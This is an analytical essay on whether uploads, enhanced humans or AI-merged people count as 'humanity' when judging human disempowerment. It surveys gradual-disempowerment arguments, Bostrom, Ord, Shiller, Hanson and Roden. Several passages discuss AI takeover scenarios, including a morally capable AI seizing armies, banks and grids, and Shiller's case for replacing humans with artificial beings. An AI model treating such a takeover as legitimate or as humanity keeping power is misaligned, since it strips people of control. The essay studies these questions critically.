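# Whether enhanced, uploaded or AI-merged humans count as humanity keeping power

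## What it means to say that humanity loses power

The disempowerment of humanity means a lasting loss of humans' collective ability to command resources and affect what happens to them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rank it with extinction among the worst outcomes AI could cause, and they mostly picture people on one side and machines on the other. That picture is a poor fit for futures in which people alter their own brains, join them to AI systems or move their minds onto computers. Whether humanity has kept its power in such a future depends on whether the resulting beings belong to humanity.

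Suppose that in 2100 uploads make every important decision. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer and reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. These uploads reproduce people born in the twentieth century, and they remember their schools and their parents' funerals. They set interest rates, command the armies and decide which research gets money. Several billion biological humans (living members of the species *Homo sapiens*) share the planet with them, eat well and hold elections. But these humans have no influence, meaning that things would have gone the same way if they had wanted something else. Has humanity kept control?

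If everyone in charge is an upload and billions of people have no say, two observers could agree entirely about who gives the orders and still disagree about whether humanity has kept power, because they disagree about who "humanity" is. One might say humanity has kept power because the rulers have names and birth certificates, and some may have held the same posts before they were uploaded. The other might disagree because billions are excluded and none of the rulers has a living brain.

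### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose power without the familiar scenario in which an AI system outwits its makers and seizes control. Firms, governments and audiences could keep choosing machines that do a job better or more cheaply, one job at a time, until humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

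Kulveit and colleagues start their argument with the reasons institutions serve people, however imperfectly. One is that people steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another, which the researchers suspect matters more, is that economies, states and cultures need human work and thought, and so cannot neglect the people who supply them. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

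In the US economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she has money to spend because someone pays for her work too. If AI replaced her labour, producers would have less reason to make what she wants, however fast total output grew.

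States also depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and willing armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can listen less to the people they govern. A state that taxed AI firms and automated its police would have even less need to listen. Culture has also had a crude safeguard, since an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to vanish with them. That safeguard would disappear once AI systems could carry the ideology instead.

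Using one of these institutions to repair another may make matters worse. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A firm or country that kept humans in charge out of principle would risk being outcompeted by rivals that did not.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, for instance because AI systems have bid up the price of land and energy. The biological humans in the 2100 case have lost power in the relative sense, which their standard of living would not show.

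Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the forecast leaves out resistance. He argues that the forecast's feedback loops only make things worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise and fight. This is a fair objection to how likely the scenario is, but it does less to undermine the idea of disempowerment, because people who organised to keep humanity in charge would still have to decide whether uploads counted as human.

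Kulveit and colleagues never say whom they count as human. The omission makes no difference to most of their argument, since the replacements they have in mind are plainly AI systems, but it matters when they explain why such systems would outcompete people. They note that software can be copied for the price of the computing power and works without tiring, and they cite *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy of uploads. Later, summarising the same book, they write of "uploaded humans" who work too fast for anyone else to compete with. If uploads are human, Hanson's economy still runs on human labour and its institutions still need humans; otherwise, the displacement of humans is complete. The mechanism works either way, and people who never uploaded lose influence over the institutions around them.

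Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to tell beneficial AI augmentation of human abilities from harmful displacement of human influence, but they don't answer it. A minister who reads her AI adviser's draft, improves it and signs it seems augmented. A minister who has signed every draft unchanged for six years seems displaced, though it is hard to say when that happened. The remedies they propose include AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests faithfully and fast enough to keep up with the competition. These delegates raise the same question, because it is unclear whether government by them would still be government by humans.

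Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the point at which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic means of regaining it, but, like the earlier work, they do not say who counts as humanity. They write that an analysis of extinction that let successors carry on humanity's future would have to define continuity. The same is true of disempowerment, where the definition is arguably more pressing because the successors and the people they came from could be alive together and want different things.

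### Who holds power, over what, and compared with when

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over does not have to disempower anyone. A basketball coach, for example, has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate.

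Gaining power-over always comes at someone's expense, because one party can dominate only if another is dominated. Power-to can increase for one person without decreasing for anyone else. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer grows rich, and her patients can do more as well. Bales uses this difference to show that the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to become powerful, which concern power-to, do not by themselves imply human disempowerment. That requires a further step, such as the systems taking resources that people need or finding it useful to control people. The same caution applies to altered humans. A woman who doubles her own intelligence has not yet taken anything from her neighbours, but she may later gain at their expense by outbidding them for land or outmanoeuvring them in every negotiation.

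Bales names two further ways for humans to lose power: incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The well-fed biological humans of 2100 are not incapacitated. Whether the uploads dominate them depends on what makes rule legitimate. Whether humanity has been disenfranchised depends on whether the uploads are part of humanity.

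The claim that "humanity has lost power" is incomplete until it specifies who held the power, over what, and compared with when. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about control, which it defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that whether humans are in control always depends on whose control is meant and at what level.

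Under Bales's definition, humanity is disenfranchised when no process in which humans play a central role shapes civilisation. He counts the whims of a single human dictator as such a process, so humanity would remain enfranchised even if one person ruled everyone else. He mostly sets aside whether any of this would be good or bad. His definition does not settle whether humanity would remain enfranchised if the dictator's upload ruled instead. Chin and colleagues allow any biological, social or cyber-physical actor, or any mixture of these, to hold control. A person fused with an AI system could therefore easily qualify, but that would not settle whether humans are in control.

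The power in question can be over something as small as one conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI language models, distinguishes the disempowerment of a user in a particular situation from the permanent, structural loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. At the other extreme, Bales imagines humans running a flourishing Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. He considers humanity largely disenfranchised in this case, but grants that some would refuse to call it disempowerment. People could also keep full control of their towns but lose control of the central bank, so anyone making a claim about humanity's power ought to specify what that power is over.

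The choice of baseline gets the least attention, but it can reverse the conclusion about whether humanity has lost power. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines human disempowerment as the loss of humans' current autonomy and dominance, so its baseline is the present. Bales instead uses the influence humanity would otherwise have had. If uploads have risen to power by 2100, biological humans will have lost a great deal compared with today, but they may have lost nothing by Bales's measure if the only alternative was rule by AI systems indifferent to everyone. Chin and colleagues also report a view on which humans never had control and so cannot lose it. That seems too strong, because in one of their own examples governments noticed that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer and banned them, and the layer began to recover.

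A mathematical model makes another baseline explicit. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats a person who takes advice from an AI system and measures her loss at time *t* as

*Dis*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)]

where *V*(alone) is what she could have attained at the start with no adviser, and E[*V*(*t*)] is the value she can expect from the way she now acts. Both terms use the goals she had at the start. This catches an adviser who talks her into wanting something else and then supplies it. Applied to someone who has altered her own mind, the same rule has an odd result: she might be far more capable than before, pursue new aims with great success, and still register as disempowered because her former self wanted other things. For a person who changes, "compared with when" also means "by whose wishes".

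### Enhancement, merging and uploading

People could come to differ from present-day humans through enhancement, uploading or merging with AI. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to alter human beings, often call the result posthuman, meaning a being that came from humans but has changed so much that it is no longer clearly human. The Transhumanist FAQ, quoted in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, allows that posthumans could be enhanced uploads, biological humans after many small changes that add up, or wholly synthetic AIs. If synthetic AIs count as posthuman, an AI takeover starts to look like power passing to humanity's descendants.

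Enhancement uses genetic changes, drugs or implants to raise a biological human's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, lists genetic technologies, nanotechnology and computer implants as possible means, and mentions longer life and greater virtue as aims alongside intelligence. An enhanced human belongs to the same species as everyone else, so by a purely biological standard, humanity loses no power if she takes charge. However, her position changes relative to the majority who are unenhanced, whether by choice or for lack of access.

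A merged human is a person whose thinking or acting runs partly through an AI system. The link may be a brain-computer interface, which connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. It may also just be constant use, as with someone who consults a model before every decision and drafts nothing without it. Enhancement and merging can use the same hardware. An implant that improves a woman's own memory enhances her, while one that lets an outside AI system suggest her next move merges her with that system. She remains a biological human in both cases, but with merging it is hard to tell how much of a decision is hers, so the question of whether AI augments or displaces humans arises within a single person.

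Uploading, or whole-brain emulation, reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain on a computer. An ordinary AI system may have learned from the writings of millions of people, but it doesn't reproduce anyone's brain. An upload has no living cells, so any case for counting it as part of humanity has to rest on its origin and on what carries over from the original person, such as memories and character. That person might die in the process or go on living alongside the copy. If copies of one woman cast nine in ten votes, it is also unclear whether many humans or only one would hold power.

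There are four competing views about who must hold power for humanity to keep it. Some people hold that only biological humans count, so humanity lost control in the 2100 case even if the uploads feel human. Others count any beings that come from humans by birth, alteration, copying or design, much as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life". A third view is that humans can stay in control by merging with AI, because the AI's abilities then belong to a person. Others hold that power must stay with the unenhanced majority, so rule by a small enhanced elite would be a loss even if every member were *Homo sapiens*.

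## The view that only biological humans count

The simplest way to limit humanity to biological humans is to equate it with the species *Homo sapiens*. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from this definition and grants that it makes extinction easy to recognise, because humanity would end when the last human died. She then argues that living human bodies are necessary but not sufficient for humanity to survive.

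### Why human bodies are not enough

Finneron-Burns tests the simple definition against three imagined futures. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive. They can feed themselves and have children, but they can't rebuild the population. The species has survived, yet she doubts that a few happy survivors would satisfy people who work to prevent extinction. She compares humanity to a forest, which outlives each of its trees but needs a certain number of them to be a forest.

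In the second future, a virus takes away people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. In another version, people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. Anyone who denies that humanity survives such a loss must think that humanity includes some human abilities.

In the third future, every human leads a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say humanity had not survived, because nobody would be flourishing. This case is less convincing than the other two. Starving and enslaved people have always belonged to humanity, and it would be strange to tell the victims of a world tyranny that humanity ended when their suffering began. She also suggests that flourishing may give humanity its value without being part of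 what humanity is. That seems a better description of this future.

### Why she still requires them

These cases might suggest defining humanity by its abilities and achievements rather than by the body. Finneron-Burns tests that idea by imagining that everyone uploads. The uploads make discoveries, have emotions and enjoy more leisure than people do now. If humanity is just reason, culture and flourishing, it has survived even though no living humans remain. Bostrom and Toby Ord, another philosopher who studies existential risk, define humanity in ways that allow this. Finneron-Burns also quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who goes further and argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives than humans, people ought to bring about their own extinction and leave the resources to those beings.

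Finneron-Burns rejects this, but she accepts that anyone who does must explain why human bodies matter apart from what people do with them. She says it matters to humans that humans are the ones reasoning and making art, because people feel kinship with their own kind. It would make no difference from a cosmic point of view. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in all three futures and also when uploads replace everyone. She considers a future of intelligent life without humans no better than extinction.

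Uploading is the only one of the four cases in which the body makes the difference, so her reason for excluding uploads is no stronger than the appeal to kinship.

### From extinction to power

Finneron-Burns is writing about extinction, so her definition needs some adapting to cover disempowerment, which leaves humans alive. The natural adaptation is that humanity keeps power as long as living humans who can reason have influence over what happens.

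Humanity could then lose power in two ways. Influence could pass to beings without human bodies, as it does in the 2100 case. Influence could also stay with humans in name while they lost the ability to reason about their decisions, as in the second future, but because of technology rather than the virus. If every minister signed AI drafts she could no longer understand, humanity would have lost power even though the ministers were alive and human.

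The flourishing requirement is harder to carry over to questions about power. If biological humans ran every government and bank so badly that everyone was miserable, including themselves, then under the full definition there would be no humanity left to hold power, even though humans were giving all the orders. It seems more sensible to drop the requirement here, since people can hold power and use it in ways that harm themselves.

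Kinship also works differently when both groups are alive. A man whose wife has uploaded may feel much closer to her than to a stranger with a human body. If felt kinship is the reason for drawing the line, he has reason to include her. A defender of the biological line could answer that the relevant kinship is with a kind of creature and not with particular people, but they would then have to justify loyalty to a kind separately.

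### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans because they are human against the charge that this is "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. He argues that people who favour humans need only mean that humans matter more to them, which is hardly surprising. They need not believe, as some critics assume, that humans matter most in the universe, because in his view the universe has no point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant.

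Other critics say that the preference needs a reason, and that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams points out that racists who had to justify themselves seldom stopped at race. They made further claims about intelligence or character, which were false and helped to keep the system going. People accept "it's a human being" as a reason without any such claims. When they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking what those human beings are like. Williams admits that this difference does not prove that the attitude is free of prejudice.

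His argument against replacing species with properties such as rationality or self-awareness is stronger. As Grau (2016) reconstructs it in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, people who favor those properties have to say why they matter. If they matter because people care about them, then people care about humans too. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, that claim again assumes the point of view of the universe. By the same reasoning, someone who counts uploads because they can think is no more neutral than someone who excludes them because they have no bodies.

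Williams then imagines aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed human prejudices, or humans themselves. The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a report of Williams's lecture, describes a gentler version in which morally superior creatures offer to take over all human government with humanity's agreement. According to Grau, Williams compares humans who resist the aliens to a cultural group resisting assimilation by another. Such a group acts out of loyalty and doesn't have to prove that its culture is the best.

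Peter Singer, the philosopher whose views Williams attacks, answers that people should side with whatever is right, even against their own species. Grau doubts that arguments will ever settle this disagreement. Still, if Williams is right, it can be reasonable to want humans to stay in charge even when somebody else would govern better.

It is less clear that his argument supports a biological line. In a summary of his talk, reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), Williams says people should argue from what they care about and "consider who might belong with 'us'", which leaves room for uploads. Grau also insists that the "human" in Williams's argument is an everyday idea of a kind of creature, which is older than genetics and does not depend on it. He is replying to the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who imagines people discovering that half the population is silicon-based.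 Savulescu expects nobody would mind much, and concludes that species does not matter. Grau agrees about the reaction but thinks it shows that people would count both groups as human.

This is a good defence of Williams, but it undermines the claim that only biological humans count. If silicon neighbours are human, being human can't depend on carbon chemistry. Uploads could still not count as human for some other reason, such as having no body, but their defenders would at least have an argument.

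Humans have only ever had to justify their preference for their own species to each other, and Williams grants that this is significant. Animals cannot ask for a justification, so he thinks the only moral question about them is how humans should treat them. Uploads could ask for one, and many would presumably say that they had been human all along.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a firmer basis for loyalty to humanity. They begin with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. Someone might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid even if a finer one could replace it. Cohen thought people had a similar reason to preserve human beings, and a further reason because "they are us". This directly answers Shiller, because it objects to replacing humans even if the replacements might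 be better. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss.

Pugh and colleagues also change Williams's burning-building thought experiment. They think a rescuer who can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien with all the abilities of a person should save the alien. If the human is a person too, they think the rescuer may choose the human. They suggest that shared history could justify this second choice, since humans developed their distinctive abilities together, without other species.

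This kind of loyalty is weak. Pugh and colleagues say it applies only after people have met their duties to non-human persons. If uploads are persons, loyalty might justify preferring human rulers when all else is equal, but it would not justify ignoring what uploads want. Shared history does not clearly exclude uploads either. An upload of a woman born in 1970 remembers living through some of that history, and if she is still the same person, she has as much claim to it as anyone.

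### Keeping hold of what humans value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives people a more self-interested reason to remain human. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines moderate enhancement as improving abilities "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Radical enhancement improves them far beyond those levels. Giving someone the memory of the best living chess player would be moderate, while letting her absorb a whole library in an afternoon would be radical. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and opposes all radical enhancement.

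Agar argues that radical enhancement would change a person's values so deeply that she would lose touch with her former life. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) sets out the steps of his argument. A radically enhanced woman would find her earlier experiences and achievements boring, and her memories of them would fade as they came to seem unimportant. Agar thinks this could amount to the end of the person she had been. She might love her new life, but he holds that people should judge the change by the values they have now, so someone who cares about her friends and her work has little reason to become a being who finds them dull.

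Agar makes a similar point about shared activities. Humans enjoy sport partly because they can imagine what the athletes are doing, and they would find it harder to engage with superhuman feats. Radically enhanced scientists might get closer to the truth about the universe, but with theories that nobody else could understand. Moderate enhancement avoids these losses because moderately enhanced people can still follow the same games and science as everyone else.

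In an open letter, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar describes radical enhancement as imprudent for the vast majority of people, but he allows exceptions. Jumping from a speeding car can make sense if the car is heading for a cliff. Similarly, people who faced certain domination by AI systems might reasonably accept radical enhancement if it was the only way to escape it.

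Agar draws his line at the present range of human abilities, not at biology. An upload with ordinary abilities and an ordinary speed of thought would not be radically enhanced in his sense, but a woman with a living body and abilities far beyond anyone's today would be. His argument also concerns what people should choose to become, and a further argument would be needed to show that those who chose badly no longer belonged to humanity.

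### How gradual change blurs the line

The view that only biological humans count needs a test of who is biologically human. The textbook test for a species is whether its members can interbreed. Bostrom objects, in a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, that this does not track what people have reason to value. If humans altered themselves until they could no longer have children with people like those alive today, he thinks the result might be very desirable. A small change to the chromosomes could prevent a group from having children with anyone else while leaving their minds and daily lives unchanged, and it would be absurd to say that power had left humanity when one of them became president. The test would also still count a woman as human if she replaced most of her brain with electronics but remained fertile.

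Grau's everyday idea of a human works better for these examples, since the people with altered chromosomes would still look and live like everyone else. However, it is too loose to be much help in deciding whether the woman with the electronic brain is human.

One species can also evolve naturally into another over many generations, even though every child belongs to the same species as its parents. Finneron-Burns notes that *Homo sapiens* could disappear in this way, and that most scholars of existential risk would probably not regard it as a disaster. On a strict reading of her definition, humanity would have ended, although nobody had died early or lost anything. She could avoid this conclusion by widening the definition. She mentions that scientists apply "human" to the whole genus *Homo*, but she limits it to *Homo sapiens* because the other species are long extinct. That reason would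 no longer hold if *Homo sapiens* had a successor.

Technology could bring about the same kind of change much faster. Brennan argues that people could reach radical enhancement through a series of moderate steps. One generation improves itself a little, its new abilities become normal, and the next generation improves on those. To prevent anyone from going through a radical change, he proposes giving some enhancements before birth or in early childhood. Nobody would then lose touch with an earlier self, which was Agar's main worry. But the first and last generations might have almost nothing in common. If each generation handed its offices to its children, no transfer of power along the way would have given anyone cause to protest.

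The same thing could happen within one life. Suppose a woman has an implant to restore her hearing, another to improve her memory and then, over thirty years, dozens more that take over one brain function after another. She is plainly a biological human after the first operation. If her last living neurons stop working and the implants carry on, she is no longer one, though she may have noticed nothing, and no single operation seems to be the one that stopped her being human in this sense.

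The usual reply is that a line can be vague and still be useful. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but noon is day and midnight is night. Agar takes this position on his distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that one may shade into the other and rests his argument on the clear cases. Defenders of the biological line can do the same. A man with a pacemaker is a biological human and an upload with no living cells is not, so the 2100 case has a clear answer.

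Finneron-Burns can't easily use this reply. In discussing the last survivors, she asks how many people it takes to make up humanity and treats the lack of an answer as evidence against the simple definition. Her own definition is at least as vague, because she doesn't say how much of a body has to be living or how much flourishing is enough. She would be more consistent if she accepted vagueness in both definitions.

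The biological line works well as long as most people clearly fall on one side of it. If half the population in 2100 were partway through a series of implants like the woman's, it would be unclear whether many of the people in charge counted as human. Governments could set a legal threshold, as they do with the voting age, but they would have to base it on something other than biology, such as whether people past the threshold still cared about the same things as everyone else. The people setting it might also have implants.

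### Enhanced people stay inside the line

Now suppose the rulers in 2100 are forty thousand enhanced people instead of uploads. Their parents edited their genes for intelligence, and they have implants that sharpen their memory. They have living human bodies, and they reason, make art and flourish. Everyone else is in the same position as before. Finneron-Burns's definition, adapted to power, implies that humanity has kept control.

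If only biological humans count, humanity therefore keeps power in one of these worlds and loses it in the other, even though the two are much the same for the people without power. A regime could also change its status under this view without sharing any of its influence, by replacing its uploads with enhanced humans who gave the same orders.

Agar's distinction would help only if the rulers were radically enhanced. The publisher's description of his earlier book, *Humanity's End*, on 49th Shelf mentions the danger of "tyranny of posthumans over humans". But forty thousand moderately enhanced people, with abilities just above today's best, could dominate everyone else, and Agar would have no reason to consider them nonhuman.

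Defenders of the biological line can reply that their view was never meant to address whether humans govern each other fairly. Bales likewise treats rule by one human dictator as compatible with humanity keeping its influence. The reply is consistent, but someone who objects to the uploads because billions of people have no say can't use the biological line to support that objection.

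## The view that humanity's heirs count, whatever they are made of

On this view, an heir is any being that comes from humans by birth, alteration, copying or design. If uploads set interest rates and command the armies in 2100, they would be heirs because they were copied from humans. Humanity would then have kept its power, provided that heirs belong to humanity.

People give two reasons for counting heirs as part of humanity. One is that heirs can do the things that make humanity worth preserving, such as reasoning, making art and acting on moral grounds. The other is that heirs come from humans, as children do. Most uploads would qualify for both reasons, but an AI system with no grasp of morality could qualify only because it came from humans.

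### Counting heirs by their abilities

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is the best-known definition of humanity by ability. He wrote it to define existential risk, the risk that such life goes extinct or permanently loses its potential for desirable development. Bostrom (2003) explains the thinking behind it in the Transhumanist FAQ, where he says that what is valuable about people is their ideals, experiences and the kinds of lives they lead, not their shape or biology. On this view, changing bodies is no great loss if all of these can continue.

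Ord's reason has more to do with morality. In his book *The Precipice*, as Finneron-Burns quotes it, he says he speaks of humanity because humans are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons. If humans give rise to new moral agents, meaning beings that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, he wants "humanity" to include them. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), he adds that chimpanzees will not work out how to save other species from extinction. Unless someone acts, nearly all species will die out in about a billion years, when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Ord mentions shading the planet from the brightening sun, which would help other animals just as much if uploads organised it.

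Protecting the ability to notice that something is wrong and fix it is a good reason to care about heirs. If that is the goal, it would be odd to treat the ability as lost while uploads were using it.

Bostrom's wording is too broad if taken literally. If humans died out and the descendants of raccoons built cities ten million years later, they would count as humanity because they would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. But Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Ord raises the same problem in the interview, so he sometimes says "humanity or our rightful heirs" instead. He would count digital beings that replaced humans only if they could fulfil humanity's potential, which he measures by the best futures realistically within reach. Successors with very little value would not count. In his view, whether successors count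 therefore depends on their origin and worth as well as their ability, although the sentence in his book about new moral agents mentions no test of worth.

### Replacing humans with something better

If abilities are what matter, machines might one day have more of them than humans do. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from the claim that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He thinks it plausible that people will soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. These creatures could have better lives than humans do but would need the planet's resources, so Shiller concludes that humans should engineer their own extinction to free those resources for them.

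This would not have to involve killing anyone. People could stop having children, and the last of them could live out their lives in comfort. But a lot depends on the assumption that people could choose the creatures' traits. The designers would have to know that the creatures were conscious and not just good at describing happiness. If they were wrong, they would have given the planet to machines with no experiences.

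Someone who defines humanity by its abilities can raise this doubt, but would struggle to say what had been lost if the creatures really were conscious, wise and happy. Shiller calls his proposal extinction, but under the ability-based definition humanity would continue in its new members, so a government that carried out the plan could correctly claim to have saved humanity.

Finneron-Burns reads Bostrom as explicitly accepting a future in which uploads or conscious AI systems had replaced everyone, and Ord as probably accepting it. She also cites Bruce Tonn, who suggests that artificial life forms could deserve the same ethical consideration as future humans. She argues that if these writers care only about what humans can do, perhaps they should stop trying to delay human extinction and instead make sure that science, art and flourishing outlast it.

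Bostrom's definition does allow such a future, but the passage she cites is his remark about interbreeding, which is about a species changing rather than being replaced by machines, and his approval depends on what the species becomes. Ord's acceptance is conditional. He compares humanity to a caterpillar that may need to become a butterfly, but he hopes that people will choose "in a very deliberate and careful manner" and warns that a bad choice would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord can accept a future without *Homo sapiens*, but this is a much weaker position than Shiller's claim that people ought to bring one about.

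### Counting heirs by their origin

Parents don't usually disown a child for being cleverer than they are or for having strange opinions. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this idea to intelligent machines, which he called "mind children". Hanson develops it in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), arguing that evolution made people fear strange and powerful rivals, and that they mistakenly direct this fear at AI. In his view, future AIs with human-level abilities are "literally our descendants", and natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants, even very different ones.

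The appeal to natural selection is weak. Selection favours parents who help their children because the children carry their genes, and AI systems carry nobody's genes. Hanson also has cultural evolution in mind, and AI systems do inherit human culture. But the fact that selection favours something does not mean people should want it. For example, people can reasonably use contraception even when having more children would spread their genes further. AI systems could also be both descendants and rivals. Grandchildren mostly take over from people who have died or retired, whereas an AI system may compete for jobs with people who still need them.

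Hanson's better argument is that distant human descendants would differ greatly from people today even if nobody built AI. A medieval bishop who saw a modern city might conclude that his descendants had abandoned almost everything that mattered, but few people would say that a foreign power had conquered humanity. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson says that anyone who expects AIs to be far more hostile than human descendants must also believe those descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts to change much faster. He asks readers how sure they are of that.

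The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, says Hanson treats the fear of AI as part of a more general fear of the future and of changing values. Hanson also accuses people who warn about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an alien group. The essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* examines this accusation and takes seriously the danger that attempts to control the future could go wrong. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that he and his friends generally welcome new technology, but worry about superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. This is a fair answer to Hanson's account of their motives, but the same worry would apply to human descendants who became much more intelligent than everyone else.

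Hanson's comparison makes it hard to exclude AI systems from humanity just for having unfamiliar values, because distant biological descendants might have unfamiliar values too. However, it doesn't prove that AI systems belong to humanity.

The case for descent is stronger if it rests on what each generation hands to the next. Finneron-Burns describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Johann Frick in which every generation starts from scratch, without knowing that anyone came before. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what people mean by humanity would be lost. An AI system that had learned from human books might then be more of an heir than a child born into one of those generations. Ord similarly says in his interview that people could not make even a crude iron shovel if their ancestors had passed nothing down.

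In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that making artificial offspring could give people's lives more meaning. By this he means constructed beings, such as intelligent robots, with a mixture of human-like and other qualities. One of his reasons concerns the "collective afterlife", the human-like lives that continue after people alive today have died. If artificial offspring can carry it on, people may have reason to care about them much as they care about future humans. But parents can love their children and still object to being controlled by them, so the wish for heirs doesn't settle who should hold power while both are alive.

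### The wider human system

If machines can be descendants, descent needs a definition that does not depend on birth. The philosopher David Roden offers one in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) and develops it in his book *Posthuman Life*. He distinguishes the biological species *Homo sapiens* from what he calls the Wide Human, the worldwide system that people form with their technology, languages and institutions. A thing belongs to this system as long as it could not keep functioning without the system and contributes something to it. Roden's examples include farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes.

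Roden argues that technology has always helped make humans what they are. Dairy farming gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk, so the first herders changed their descendants' bodies without meaning to. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that early symbols had a similar effect on the brain by favouring people who learned language easily. People today can divide large numbers only because someone taught them numerals and long division. Technology also depends on people, because cities and financial markets would stop working without them.

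Roden then defines a "wide descendant" as a being that results from a technical process caused by some part of the human system or by an earlier wide descendant. An AI system built by engineers is therefore a wide descendant, as are the systems it designs and their successors, however many generations follow.

However, Roden does not think that descent is enough to make something human. In his view, a descendant becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave the human system and act outside it, and anything descended from that being is posthuman too. He calls this departure disconnection and compares it to going feral. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) explains that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise a phone would become posthuman when its owner threw it away. An agent, in his sense, is roughly a system that can maintain itself by using the world around it.

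This test doesn't require a list of the traits that make someone human. Roden compares disconnection to a new species splitting off from an old one, and thinks it could happen gradually or only in part. Posthumans need not be better than humans, or even cleverer in every way. He imagines beings that think together without language and have lost the ability to form beliefs that a sentence could express. Such beings and humans might be unable to take part in each other's societies.

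A review of *Posthuman Life* points out that posthumans could also be agents without being moral agents. An AI system like this would descend from humans, but Ord would have no reason to include it in humanity.

If an AI system broke free of human society and took control of it, Roden's test would have the advantage of letting him say that something nonhuman was in charge, even though humans had made it. But the test is about independence, and a ruler can depend on the people it rules. An AI system that governs the world but needs ten thousand technicians to run its power stations still belongs to the Wide Human. If it then learns to run the stations itself, it can become posthuman, although nobody has any less say than before. Similarly, whether the uploads of 2100 belonged to the Wide Human could depend on who repaired their computers.

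Roden was not trying to define who holds power, and he later doubted the boundary. In the 2018 article, he accepts that his account gives no criteria for recognising a disconnection when it happens. He also suspects that the idea of a wide human system may be another way of asserting human privilege.

### Why a wide definition can make disempowerment impossible

Suppose a company builds an AI system that understands moral arguments and sometimes acts on them. The system takes over the armies, the banks and the power grid, and nobody can remove it. Ord's definition of humanity includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to, so it includes this system. One member of humanity now holds all the power, as a human dictator might, and Bales considers humanity to have kept its influence in the dictator's case. Together, these views imply that the takeover has not disempowered humanity.

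The same reasoning applies to any AI system that is a moral agent. Even if it imprisoned every biological human, humanity would still be in power under this definition. The definition therefore rules out one of the main dangers of AI without making anyone safer. A company could reduce the risk of "human disempowerment" by teaching its AI system enough ethics to make it a moral agent. This might not make the system any less likely to seize power, because a moral agent can recognise moral reasons and still ignore them, as human tyrants do.

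A definition based only on descent is worse in this respect. People, or machines that people made, built every AI system on Earth. If that were enough to make a system part of humanity, a takeover by a system with no moral understanding would also count as humanity staying in charge.

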